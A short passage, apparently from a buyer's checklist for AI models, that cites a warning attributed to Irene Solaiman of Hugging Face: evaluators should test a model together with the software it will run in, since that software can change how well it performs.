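- Did anyone test the model together with the software that we will run it in?

The last question comes from a warning by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, reported by EconoTimes. She said that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A supplier can't answer for software the customer built, so the customer has to test the finished system itself.
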